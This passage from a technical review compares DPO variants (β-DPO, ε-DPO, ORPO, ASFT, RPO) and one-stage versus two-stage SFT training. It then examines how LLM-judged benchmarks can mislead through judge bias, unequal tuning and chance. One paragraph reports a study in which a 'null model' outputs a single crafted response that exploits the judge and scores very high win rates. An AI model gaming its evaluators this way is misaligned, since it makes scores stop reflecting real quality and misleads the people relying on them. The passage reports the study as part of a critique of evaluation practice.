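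where the constant depends only on the prompt. ε-DPO treats the current policy as the optimal one for the current β and mixes its logits with the reference's, using κ = 1 + ε for a slightly smaller β and κ = 1 − ε for a slightly larger one. DPO computes both sets of logits anyway, so this requires no extra pass through either model. If the log-probability gap between the two responses grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller β. If it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the larger one. Otherwise β stays the same. After each update, the average over the batch becomes the new baseline.

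Applying the formula to whole responses would change the log-probability gap by exactly (κ − 1)Δ, where Δ is DPO's gap between log ratios. A smaller β would therefore help when Δ is positive, and a larger one when it is negative. ε-DPO mixes and renormalises the logits token by token, so its decisions can differ, but the tendency is the same. Lee and colleagues found that pairs given a larger β had smaller implicit-reward gaps on average.

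β-DPO and ε-DPO move β in opposite directions. β-DPO raises it when the gap is large, to make updates more cautious, whereas ε-DPO raises it on pairs that confuse the model, to strengthen their gradient. Adam does not cancel this strengthening, because β differs within the batch. Part of ε-DPO's effect may also come from the moving baseline. With ε = 0.01, a hundred steps in which every pair received the smaller value would reduce β by a factor of 2.7.

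Both papers report gains on AlpacaEval 2. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Wu and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 43.4% with β-DPO and 40.4% with DPO. Lee and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% for ε-DPO. On Arena-Hard, they reported 36.7% for ε-DPO and 32.6% for DPO. Results on Mistral 7B Instruct were more mixed. β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.0% to 23.6%, but the unadjusted rate fell from 21.6% to 20.4%. ε-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 35.6% but scored 17.2% on Arena-Hard, below SimPO's 21.0%.

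Lee and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on the HH data with four starting values of β, from 0.01 to 0.5. They included TR-DPO in the comparison, an earlier method that updates the reference policy during training but keeps β fixed. At the same KL divergence, ε-DPO achieved a higher win rate than TR-DPO, and ε-DPO's best result was better than DPO's.

The baselines make the gains on AlpacaEval 2 hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues took their figures for the other methods from earlier papers instead of retraining the models. They report 26.8% for DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct, from the SimPO paper, while Wu and colleagues measured 21.0% in what they describe as the same setting. This difference of almost six points is more than twice β-DPO's gain, and the 26.8% for plain DPO is higher than β-DPO's result. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, β-DPO's result is about the same as the 43.7% that Zhao and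 colleagues got by tuning plain DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept β constant within each run, so their comparison does not test either rule.

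## Supervised fine-tuning before or during preference training

β limits how far preference training moves a model, and the starting point determines how far the model has to move. Most recipes put SFT first, so that preference training begins with a model that already answers prompts. ORPO and ASFT can start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, because their loss contains an SFT term as well as a preference term.

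### What a prior SFT stage supplies

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a common first stage of alignment pipelines. A base model may follow a question with more questions or a one-word reply. SFT trains it to respond in the expected form, and the resulting model also serves as DPO's reference policy.

SFT also makes responses like those in the preference pairs more probable, which matters because DPO's optimal policy only reweights what the reference policy already produces. Suppose a base model writes a step-by-step solution to a maths problem once in a million attempts and otherwise gives a bare answer, and the step-by-step solution earns a reward higher by 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a step-by-step solution by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the probability rises to only 2%. If SFT first raises the probability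 to 50%, the same reward difference raises it to 99.995%. A smaller β would also help, since at β = 0.05 the optimal policy would write step-by-step solutions 99.8% of the time even without SFT.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found a similar problem in practice, which they call a cold start. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 10,000 pairs of solutions to grade-school maths problems, without prior SFT. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the system message told it to work step by step. After DPO, the model reasoned in steps more often, but it didn't learn the required format and barely improved in accuracy. Using 10% of the same data budget for SFT examples fixed the format, and they report gains of 15–20% on benchmarks such as GSM8K. Lowering β without SFT helped slightly, as the calculation suggests.

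The cold start was milder for tasks that mainly concern style. With enough pairs, the 8B model learned to summarise and follow instructions through DPO alone, while the 1B and 3B models improved little or not at all. *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (2025) also cites earlier evidence that preference training must start from an SFT-trained model to converge stably. But this evidence concerns fixed preference data. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that some recent reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning without any SFT, and those models learned from answers they sampled themselves.

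### ORPO's case for one stage

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO because, in their test, supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses also raised the probability of rejected ones, sometimes above that of the chosen ones.

The gradients from the analysis of likelihood displacement explain why both probabilities rise. An SFT step moves the weights in the direction of $g_w$, the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability. To first order, this changes the rejected response's log-probability in proportion to $g_w \cdot g_l$, where $g_l$ is the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability. Two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic, vocabulary and format, so this product tends to be positive and both responses become more probable.

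Hong and colleagues concluded that a mild penalty on rejected responses during SFT would make a separate preference stage unnecessary. They chose log odds partly because they feared that a ratio of plain probabilities would suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model that had not yet adapted to the task. For example, suppose the chosen response has a length-normalised probability of 0.6. The preference loss falls to 0.105 when the ratio between the two responses is 9. To reach this ratio with plain probabilities, the rejected response's probability must fall to 0.067, but with odds it only has to fall to 0.143.

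Their models did well on AlpacaEval 2 by the standards of early 2024. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 without the length adjustment that was introduced later.

| Base model | ORPO | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 6.35% | SFT 0.11%, SFT then DPO 0.78% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.44% | Llama 2 Chat 7B 4.96%, Llama 2 Chat 13B 7.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.33%, or 12.20% with cleaned data | Zephyr β 10.99% |

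These results don't establish that one stage is better than two. For DPO, Hong and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the highest rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues later tried. On Llama 2, their SFT and SFT-plus-DPO runs produced outputs that they couldn't evaluate. SFT alone also failed, so the cause was probably something in the setup. The table instead compares ORPO with Meta's chat models, which had different training data. Zephyr β is a better comparison because its developers trained Mistral 7B with SFT on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations and then DPO on UltraFeedback. ORPO led Zephyr β by 0.34 points on the original data, but each model's score had a standard error of about one point.

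Hong and colleagues also compared ORPO with DPO on very small OPT models, using a reward model as the judge. On Anthropic's HH dataset, ORPO won 41.7% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, it won 48.8%, 50.5% and 57.8%. They took this as a sign that ORPO's advantage grows with model size, but the DPO baseline used the same β throughout.

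### ASFT's case

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *ASFT* that losses based on the Bradley–Terry model depend too much on the starting model. If the chosen and rejected responses have probabilities $x_w$ and $x_l$, the derivative of a pairwise loss on the log-probabilities with respect to $x_l$ is $x_w/x_l$ times as large in magnitude as the derivative with respect to $x_w$. Wang and colleagues infer that once the rejected response is less likely than the chosen one, training mostly lowers its probability further and does little to raise that of the chosen response. The derivatives of ASFT's preference term are $-1/x_w$ and $1/(1 - x_l)$, so the gradient for the chosen response is large when that response is unlikely. They conclude that ASFT works from any starting point and needs neither a reference policy nor a prior SFT stage.

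Much of the imbalance comes from taking the derivatives with respect to probabilities. Multiplying each derivative by the corresponding probability gives the derivative with respect to the log-probability, and for a pairwise loss the two log-probability derivatives are equal and opposite. Training changes the weights, so which response's log-probability changes more depends on the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights.

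Wang and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already instruction-tuned, so their experiments also didn't test training from a base model. ASFT reached 32.5% on Arena-Hard, against 31.8% for DPO, 28.4% for ORPO and 21.9% for the starting model. Its 0.7-point lead over DPO is too small to mean much on 500 queries. Wang and colleagues also report that ASFT made more errors on mathematical reasoning problems than the other methods.

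### Whether the SFT term is redundant

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the preference terms of ORPO and ASFT already contain an SFT loss, so the extra SFT term may be unnecessary. For ASFT this is easy to verify. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the length-normalised probabilities, and the SFT loss also divided by length, the whole one-stage loss is

$$-\log p_w + \lambda\big[-\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l)\big] = -(1 + \lambda)\log p_w - \lambda \log(1 - p_l)$$

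SFT adds no new kind of term to the loss, but it changes the relative weight of the two responses' logarithms, which are otherwise weighted equally. With the SFT term, the chosen response's logarithm has twice the weight of the rejected one's at λ = 1, and 11 times the weight at λ = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used.

The argument fails for ORPO, whose preference term depends only on the ratio of the two odds:

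$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) = \log\left(1 + \frac{p_l/(1 - p_l)}{p_w/(1 - p_w)}\right)$$

Suppose the chosen response's probability $p_w$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the rejected response's probability $p_l$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. An SFT loss, $-\log p_w$, would rise from 0.916 to 1.204. ORPO's preference term instead falls from 0.318 to 0.231, because the rejected response's odds have fallen by a larger factor. Gorbatovski and colleagues obtain $-\log p_w$ by writing ORPO's term as ASFT's term plus a correction, but the correction also depends on $p_w$. In this example, the correction and the other part of ASFT's term, $-\log(1-p_l)$, together fall by more than $-\log p_w$ rises.

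In the complete one-stage ORPO loss, the SFT term opposes this change, so the total loss would fall only if λ were above about 3.3. At $p_w = 0.4$ and $p_l = 0.2$, the preference term raises $\log p_w$ with a strength of 0.45λ and lowers $\log p_l$ with a strength of 0.34λ, while the SFT term raises $\log p_w$ with a strength of 1. At λ = 0.1, as in ORPO's original settings, about 96% of the push on the chosen response therefore comes from the SFT term.

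Hong and colleagues varied λ when training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. At λ = 0.1, the probability of the chosen responses rose and that of the rejected ones did not fall. At 0.5, the first rose and the second fell. At 1.0, both fell, so a full-strength SFT term doesn't always keep the chosen responses from losing probability. On MT-Bench, the model trained with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one trained with 0.1 on extraction, maths and reasoning, but better on role play and humanities questions.

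### One stage against two on Llama 3.1 8B

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether a separate SFT stage produces better models, using ORPO and ASFT without the added β to train Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. They trained the base model with the original one-stage losses. They also ran SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses and then trained the resulting model in two ways, with the preference terms alone and with the SFT term kept in the loss.

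| Training | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO, Arena-Hard | ASFT, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage from the base model | 14.8% | 14.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then preference term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% | 15.3% | 10.6% |
| SFT, then preference term plus SFT term | 13.4% | 11.4% | 7.7% | 7.5% |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates with standard errors of 0.6 to 0.8 points. SFT alone scored 6.7%. DPO after SFT scored 23.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.5% on Arena-Hard, so two-stage ORPO was about as good as DPO.

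ORPO gained more than nine points from the separate SFT stage, far more than the benchmark's uncertainty. ASFT gained 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.1 on Arena-Hard. ASFT may have gained less because the model had already been through SFT on the chosen responses, and at β = 1 ASFT's preference term mostly repeats that training.

The amount of data does not explain the gain. All the runs used the same UltraFeedback examples. The two-stage models trained on the chosen responses twice, once in each stage, and on the rejected ones once. The best one-stage models trained for two epochs (passes through the data), so they trained on both kinds of response twice. The hyperparameter search also favoured one-stage training, since it covered 24 combinations of three learning rates, four values of λ and one or two epochs, while the search for two-stage runs without an SFT term covered only three learning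 rates.

The one-stage and two-stage runs used different learning rates, perhaps unavoidably. The one-stage runs used 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵, because a base model has to change a lot to become an assistant. The two-stage runs used 6 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the preference stage. The comparison therefore changes both the order of training and the size of the steps on the preference term, and part of the benefit may come from the smaller steps.

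The best one-stage settings were also at the edge of the grid. The best λ was the largest tried, 1, and the best learning rate for one-stage ORPO was the highest tried. A larger λ might have narrowed the gap. The two-stage results may also be somewhat too low, because those runs used the same prompts in both stages. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided such reuse because it had lowered performance in their early experiments.

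Keeping the SFT term was harmful here, as the low scores in the last row of the table show. After SFT, the loss on the chosen responses is still well above zero, so its gradient remains large. Because Adam keeps the overall step size roughly constant, a large SFT gradient leaves less of each step for the preference term. This would explain why ORPO scored 10.7 points lower with the SFT term than without it. However, the harm depends on the term's weight, and Gorbatovski and colleagues describe a search over λ only for the runs from the base model.

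### How much SFT a model needs

Gorbatovski and colleagues next varied the amount of SFT data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 conversations. They then applied each of the eight methods to these seven models and to the base model. ORPO and ASFT used only their preference terms.

After supervised fine-tuning on about 10% of UltraChat, the methods reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score they had with the full dataset. That 10% is roughly 21,000 conversations, or 162 weight updates at the team's batch size of 128. The remaining gap of up to 5% can still matter in a close comparison, since 5% of ORPO's best score of 28.25% is 1.4 points.

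Every method did much worse when trained from the base model. For ORPO, this is close to a direct test of the redundancy argument, because its preference term was used without any SFT. ORPO did much worse this way than after a small amount of SFT.

The methods ranked differently when SFT data were scarce. With 1% to 5% of UltraChat, DPO and IPO did best. At 3%, ASFT beat the other pointwise methods as well as ORPO and SimPO, although it is usually among the weakest. The SFT contained in its preference term may have made up for some of the missing SFT stage. Above 5%, the pairwise methods were generally ahead. The differences at low volumes are less reliable because the team reused the settings that had worked best with all of UltraChat. A model trained on 1% of the data gets only 16 SFT updates and may need a higher learning rate in the preference stage.

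The kind of SFT data also seems to matter. Untempered ORPO scored 24.1% after SFT on UltraFeedback's 61,135 chosen responses and about 24.8% after SFT on all of UltraChat. Untempered ASFT scored 16.4% and about 12.6%, respectively. The UltraFeedback responses worked about as well for ORPO and better for ASFT with less than a third as many examples, probably because they came from the same data as the preference pairs.

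In this test, adding SFT data did not reduce the number of preference pairs. Raghavendra and colleagues studied the harder case of a fixed budget, where each SFT example means one fewer preference pair. In more than 1,000 runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and DPO. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths.

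With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, the best split usually gave most of the budget to preference pairs, for example three pairs for each SFT example. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT worked as well as 20,000 examples with three quarters for SFT. The pattern was similar for KTO. In maths, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

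Annotation prices strengthen the case for preference pairs. Using GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each SFT answer and $0.0011 for each preference judgment. Earlier estimates for human annotators were $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a judgment. More SFT data was worthwhile only when the budget was small or an SFT answer cost much less than a judgment.

In both studies, a modest amount of SFT was enough to prepare a model for preference training. The studies used models of at most 8 billion parameters and a few kinds of task, and Raghavendra and colleagues trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights. Neither study shows how much SFT a model needs to learn a new skill that the preference pairs don't cover.

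### SFT terms added to DPO

A developer can also do SFT first and then add a light SFT term to DPO, to keep the chosen response from losing probability. The loss on a pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_w - r_l)\big) - \mu \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where μ is the weight of the SFT term. Dividing by μ turns this into a one-stage loss with λ = 1/μ, so the difference from ORPO lies in the score and the starting model.

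*3D-Properties* (2024) explains the benefit through the gradients. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, DPO's gradient on the chosen response vanishes, but the SFT term keeps pushing that response's probability up. At β = 0.1 and μ = 0.005, DPO's gradient on each response's log-probability starts at a magnitude of 0.05, and the SFT term adds only a tenth of that for the chosen response. Once the gap between the log ratios has grown to 50, DPO's gradient has shrunk to 0.0007, and the SFT term's is more than seven times as large. A small μ therefore hardly affects early learning but limits likelihood displacement later.

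*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the same term. Several reward functions can fit the recorded preferences but may disagree about responses that the data don't cover. Looking for a policy that does well even under an unfavourable one of these functions leads to a preference loss plus an SFT loss. The paper calls this method regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and compares it with DPO, starting from a 7B Gemma model after SFT.

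| Benchmark | SFT model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC Challenge | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| MBPP Plus | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

RPO was better on three benchmarks and about equal on the other two. The largest gain was in school maths, where DPO hadn't improved on the SFT model. A correct maths solution has few correct alternatives, so lowering its probability is more likely to cause errors than in open-ended chat.

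Razin and colleagues' safety experiment also supports an SFT term, which prevented the fall in refusal rates, although filtering out similar pairs worked better. These results don't contradict Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that keeping the SFT term after SFT was harmful, because their setup differed. They used the ORPO or ASFT loss and benchmarks that reward open-ended answers, and their SFT term may have had a much larger weight relative to the preference term.

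### Joint training and current recipes

More recent arguments for joint training concern forgetting. When preference training follows SFT, the model can lose some of what it learned from the SFT data because the loss no longer includes them. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando et al., 2025) examines this problem and proposes training on both objectives together. Unlike ORPO, it takes the SFT examples from a separate dataset, so the model can keep training on skills that the preference pairs don't cover. The comparison of one and two stages by Gorbatovski and colleagues took its SFT examples from the preference data and did not measure forgetting, so it isn't evidence against this kind of joint training.

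Well-known open recipes still keep the stages separate. Raghavendra and colleagues cite Llama 3 and Tülu 3, a post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, as examples of SFT followed by preference training, both with DPO. Olmo 3, which the same institute released in late 2025, also uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. These recipes show what experienced teams prefer, but they have many other parts, so they don't isolate the effect of doing SFT before DPO.

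### When one stage is still reasonable

The memory and computation savings usually cited in favor of one stage come from scoring responses without a reference model. Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs no reference model and therefore half as many forward passes per batch as DPO. Wang and colleagues measured 13% less training time and 16.7% less peak memory for ASFT than for methods with a reference model. Two-stage training gets the same advantage if the second stage uses SimPO or ORPO's preference term, and nearly the same if it uses DPO with precomputed reference log-probabilities.

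One-stage training saves the separate SFT run. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, a backward pass takes roughly two, so training on one response takes three. If all responses have the same length, one epoch of ORPO takes 6 units per pair. An epoch of SFT on the chosen responses followed by an epoch of a reference-free preference loss takes 9, and using DPO instead, with its reference model running during training, takes 11. ORPO therefore uses a third less compute than the reference-free pipeline, but only if one epoch is enough. With the two epochs that worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues, it takes 12 units.

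Training in one stage therefore makes most sense for a quick first model, when a team has a single preference dataset and can do only one short run. It also avoids storing and tuning an intermediate model. A team that can start from a public instruction-tuned model has less reason to train in one stage, because that model has already been through SFT.

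## How benchmarks can mislead comparisons

Many of the results so far are differences of a few points on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. A better loss could explain such a difference, but so could the judge's biases, unequal tuning or chance.

### From a judge's verdict to a score

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and a judge based on the same model. For each of the 805 instructions, the judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as the baseline scores 50%.

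Because the judge tends to prefer longer answers, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a correction. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability of a win on each instruction $x$:

$$\sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the model and the baseline, θ is the model's general advantage, φ is the effect of length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. It estimates what the model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

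For example, with θ = −0.5 and φ = 0.8, and ignoring the last term, the regression predicts a win probability of 53% for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the length term, it predicts 38%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be either concise or detailed. Between the concise and detailed prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1's corrected rate, however, still rose from 18.2% to 30.3%. Some of that rise may reflect better answers, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

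The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). But the 38 models in that test differed widely in ability, which makes them much easier to rank than eight versions of one model trained with different losses.

For each of Arena-Hard's 500 queries, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the two models' answers on a five-point scale. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) says that the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges favour answers in a particular position. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the 1,000 verdicts into a score. In its usual form, MT-Bench has no baseline, and its score is the average grade.

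### What the error bars cover

AlpacaEval 2 comes with a standard error, and Arena-Hard with a 95% confidence interval from bootstrapping, which recomputes the score many times on random resamples of the judgments. Feuer and colleagues put this interval at up to 4 points for models near the middle of the scale. A win rate of 50% on 500 independent prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points, which gives a similar interval.

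These estimates cover how much one trained model's score would change with another sample of similar prompts. They do not cover variation from retraining the model with a different random seed, which changes the order of the data. They also hold the judge, its instructions and the baseline fixed. Feuer and colleagues varied such choices on Arena-Hard and found that the baseline and the judge's instructions had the largest effect.

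Comparing two models' separate error bars can also hide a real difference, because it ignores that both models answer the same prompts. Suppose model A beats the baseline on 30% of 805 prompts and model B on 27%. If the results were independent, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points. But suppose both models win on 21% of the prompts, only A wins on 9%, and only B wins on 6%. Comparing them prompt by prompt then gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so the difference is more than twice its standard error.

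### Judges that reward style

A model can score highly on a benchmark without giving useful answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same response to every prompt. With a response designed to exploit the judge, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such a response by accident, and anyone who read the outputs would notice. But the result shows that length correction doesn't protect against other ways of exploiting a judge.

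The judge's subtler preferences are a more realistic problem. Feuer and colleagues had Arena-Hard's judge rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall quality. The correlation with the overall score, averaged over four judge models, was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't establish that style causes the verdict, because the same judge gave all the ratings and may not have distinguished the criteria well.

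Feuer and colleagues therefore also altered the answers of one DPO-trained model and measured how much its score fell.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge in this test, GPT-4o mini, penalized a sarcastic tone far more than a factual error. It is a small model and may miss errors that a stronger judge would catch.

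In the same paper, Arena-Hard correlated well with Chatbot Arena across eight leading models (0.81), but less well with two test suites that have known correct answers, LiveBench (0.51) and HELM (0.40). Human voters may share some of the judge's preferences, so an answer that both prefer is not necessarily correct.

A preference for longer answers is partly justified. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) splits the win rate into desirability, such as correctness and lack of toxicity, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. In its experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass, so a full length correction can also remove credit for useful content.

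Studies of preference losses have another problem when related models produce the training labels and judge the benchmark outputs, as they do for UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2. A loss that fits the training pairs more closely may score higher partly because the model has learned the style that GPT-4 rates highly.

Evaluation practice has changed since 2024. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used a second version of Arena-Hard and two open judge models from different developers, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B. Anyone can rerun these judges, whereas a company can withdraw a proprietary one. For Arena-Hard and a pairwise form of MT-Bench, they also replaced the usual baseline with each model's own SFT checkpoint, so the score measures what preference training added. They still used AlpacaEval 2, with its 805 prompts and a GPT-4 reference.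 They note that adding a second judge doesn't rule out biases that both judges share.

### How unequal effort and chance create a winner

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison can favour a new method because its inventors tuned it more than the baseline. For example, when Zhao and colleagues tuned plain DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, it scored as well as β-DPO, so a better-tuned baseline would have removed β-DPO's reported advantage on that model.

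Tuning biases a method's score upward when researchers choose settings on the same benchmark they report. Suppose a method has 24 equally good settings, and each measured score has an independent random error of 0.7 points. The best of the 24 scores will on average be 1.4 points too high, while the score of a baseline run only once will not have this bias. Enlarging the grid from 24 to 44 settings adds only about 0.2 points to the bias, so moderately unequal grids matter much less than comparing a tuned method with an untuned one.

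The best score that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B may be due to luck rather than a good setting, since it was well above the average of ORPO's top three settings. Checking this would require training the winning setting again with new seeds.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show how much individual results can vary. They trained Pythia-2.8B by reinforcement learning to beat its starting model. One objective maximised the average probability of winning, and another maximised the average log odds. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, with one of their preference models, the win rates were as follows.

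| KL penalty β | Probability of winning | Log odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| 0.01 | 69.9% | 42.0% |
| 0.1 | 65.9% | 48.7% |
| 1 | 43.2% | 69.2% |

The stated uncertainty of each figure was at most 1.5 points. Testing only β = 0.01 would have shown a 28-point advantage for the first objective, and testing only β = 1 would have shown a 26-point advantage for the second. Across 72 combinations of dataset, preference model, objective and β, no objective was consistently best. Zhang and Ranganath attribute much of the variation to whether the optimisation succeeded, and recommend using several seeds. They used reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how much DPO varies between runs.

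The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. Eight methods form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and each pair had a 5% chance of a false positive, a single benchmark would produce 1.4 false positives on average. Testing on more benchmarks and base models multiplies that number.

Changing the SFT checkpoint can reverse a ranking, as when ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO after very little SFT. Feuer and colleagues analyzed public post-training methods and found that the amount of SFT data and the variety of its prompts best predicted scores on tests with known answers. If two methods start from different checkpoints, their final scores therefore reflect the SFT data as well as the losses.

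Papers can run the same benchmark with different settings. For AlpacaEval 2, Zhao and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, while Mahadik and colleagues always took the most probable token and stopped at 2,048. If a paper copies a baseline score from another paper, its comparison mixes the effect of such differences with the effect of the loss. Different settings may partly explain why published scores for DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct differ by almost six points.

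### How much DPO depends on its settings

Mahadik and colleagues measured how much a poor choice of settings can hurt results. They trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters using SFT on 1.9 million examples. They then ran DPO on 258,622 pairs from Dolci, the data collection behind Olmo 3. Every size was trained with the same nine settings, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Each size also had between one and nine more settings, for example with lower learning rates. The DPO runs and their evaluation, including tests on Llama models and on UltraFeedback, took 11,849 GPU-hours on H100s.

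Four of the eleven benchmarks were chat benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating based on comparisons with a pool of other models. The other seven were static benchmarks, which have fixed answers or automatic checks, and covered science, school maths, common sense, truthfulness and exact instruction following.

On the 4B model, the best and worst of 16 settings were about 295 Elo points apart, although the learning rate and β each varied only by a factor of eight. A gap that large means the best model would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points (a 73.3% win rate), and the worst settings left the model below that checkpoint. An unlucky choice of settings for the DPO baseline can therefore make almost any new method look good. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the 295 points must be due to chance,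 but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a range.

#### Validation loss

An obvious way to choose settings is to compare the DPO loss on held-out pairs. Mahadik and colleagues tested this with 1,300 pairs and measured the cost of the choice as normalised regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the chosen setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

Regret is 0 when the choice was the best available and 1 when it was the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. At 0.6B, this method picked the worst setting for chat.

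Part of the problem is that loss values at different β are not comparable. But comparing only runs with the same β and different learning rates didn't solve it. The rank correlation between low loss and overall quality then ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. The share of training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly predicted quality very well at 0.6B and 1.7B, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but was useless or misleading for the larger models.

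In a preliminary search with β values up to 1, selecting the setting with the lowest validation loss worked better, with an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. Validation loss may therefore help rule out very bad settings but not identify the best of the reasonable ones.

#### Agreement between benchmarks and judges

The table gives rank correlations between orderings of the DPO settings. The first two columns are averages over all pairs of benchmarks in a group, and the third compares the two judges' combined chat rankings. The last column compares the overall ranking after about 30% of training with the final ranking.

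| Qwen3 size | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks | Two judges | 30% of training and final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The chat benchmarks largely agreed with one another, while the static ones hardly agreed at all. This doesn't make the chat benchmarks more accurate, because all four rely on a judge and may share its biases, whereas the static ones are designed to test different abilities. The best learning rate for the 8B model was also different, at 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat benchmarks and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on the static ones.

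The two judges agreed closely except at 0.6B, perhaps because the smallest model's answers barely differed between settings. Agreement was weaker on individual benchmarks, for example 0.45 for MT-Bench at 14B, so averaging several benchmarks makes the result less dependent on the judge.

Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and Elo correlated with one another at 0.87 or more, but AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all three, from −0.17 to −0.42. Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is AlpacaEval 2's one-token verdict, which gives the judge no room to reason, but they did not test this. This matters because many of Gorbatovski and colleagues' main results come from this model and AlpacaEval 2. However, the correlations are imprecise because they are based on only nine settings, and Gorbatovski and colleagues also report Arena-Hard results, which makes their findings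 less dependent on AlpacaEval 2.

#### Settings that do not transfer

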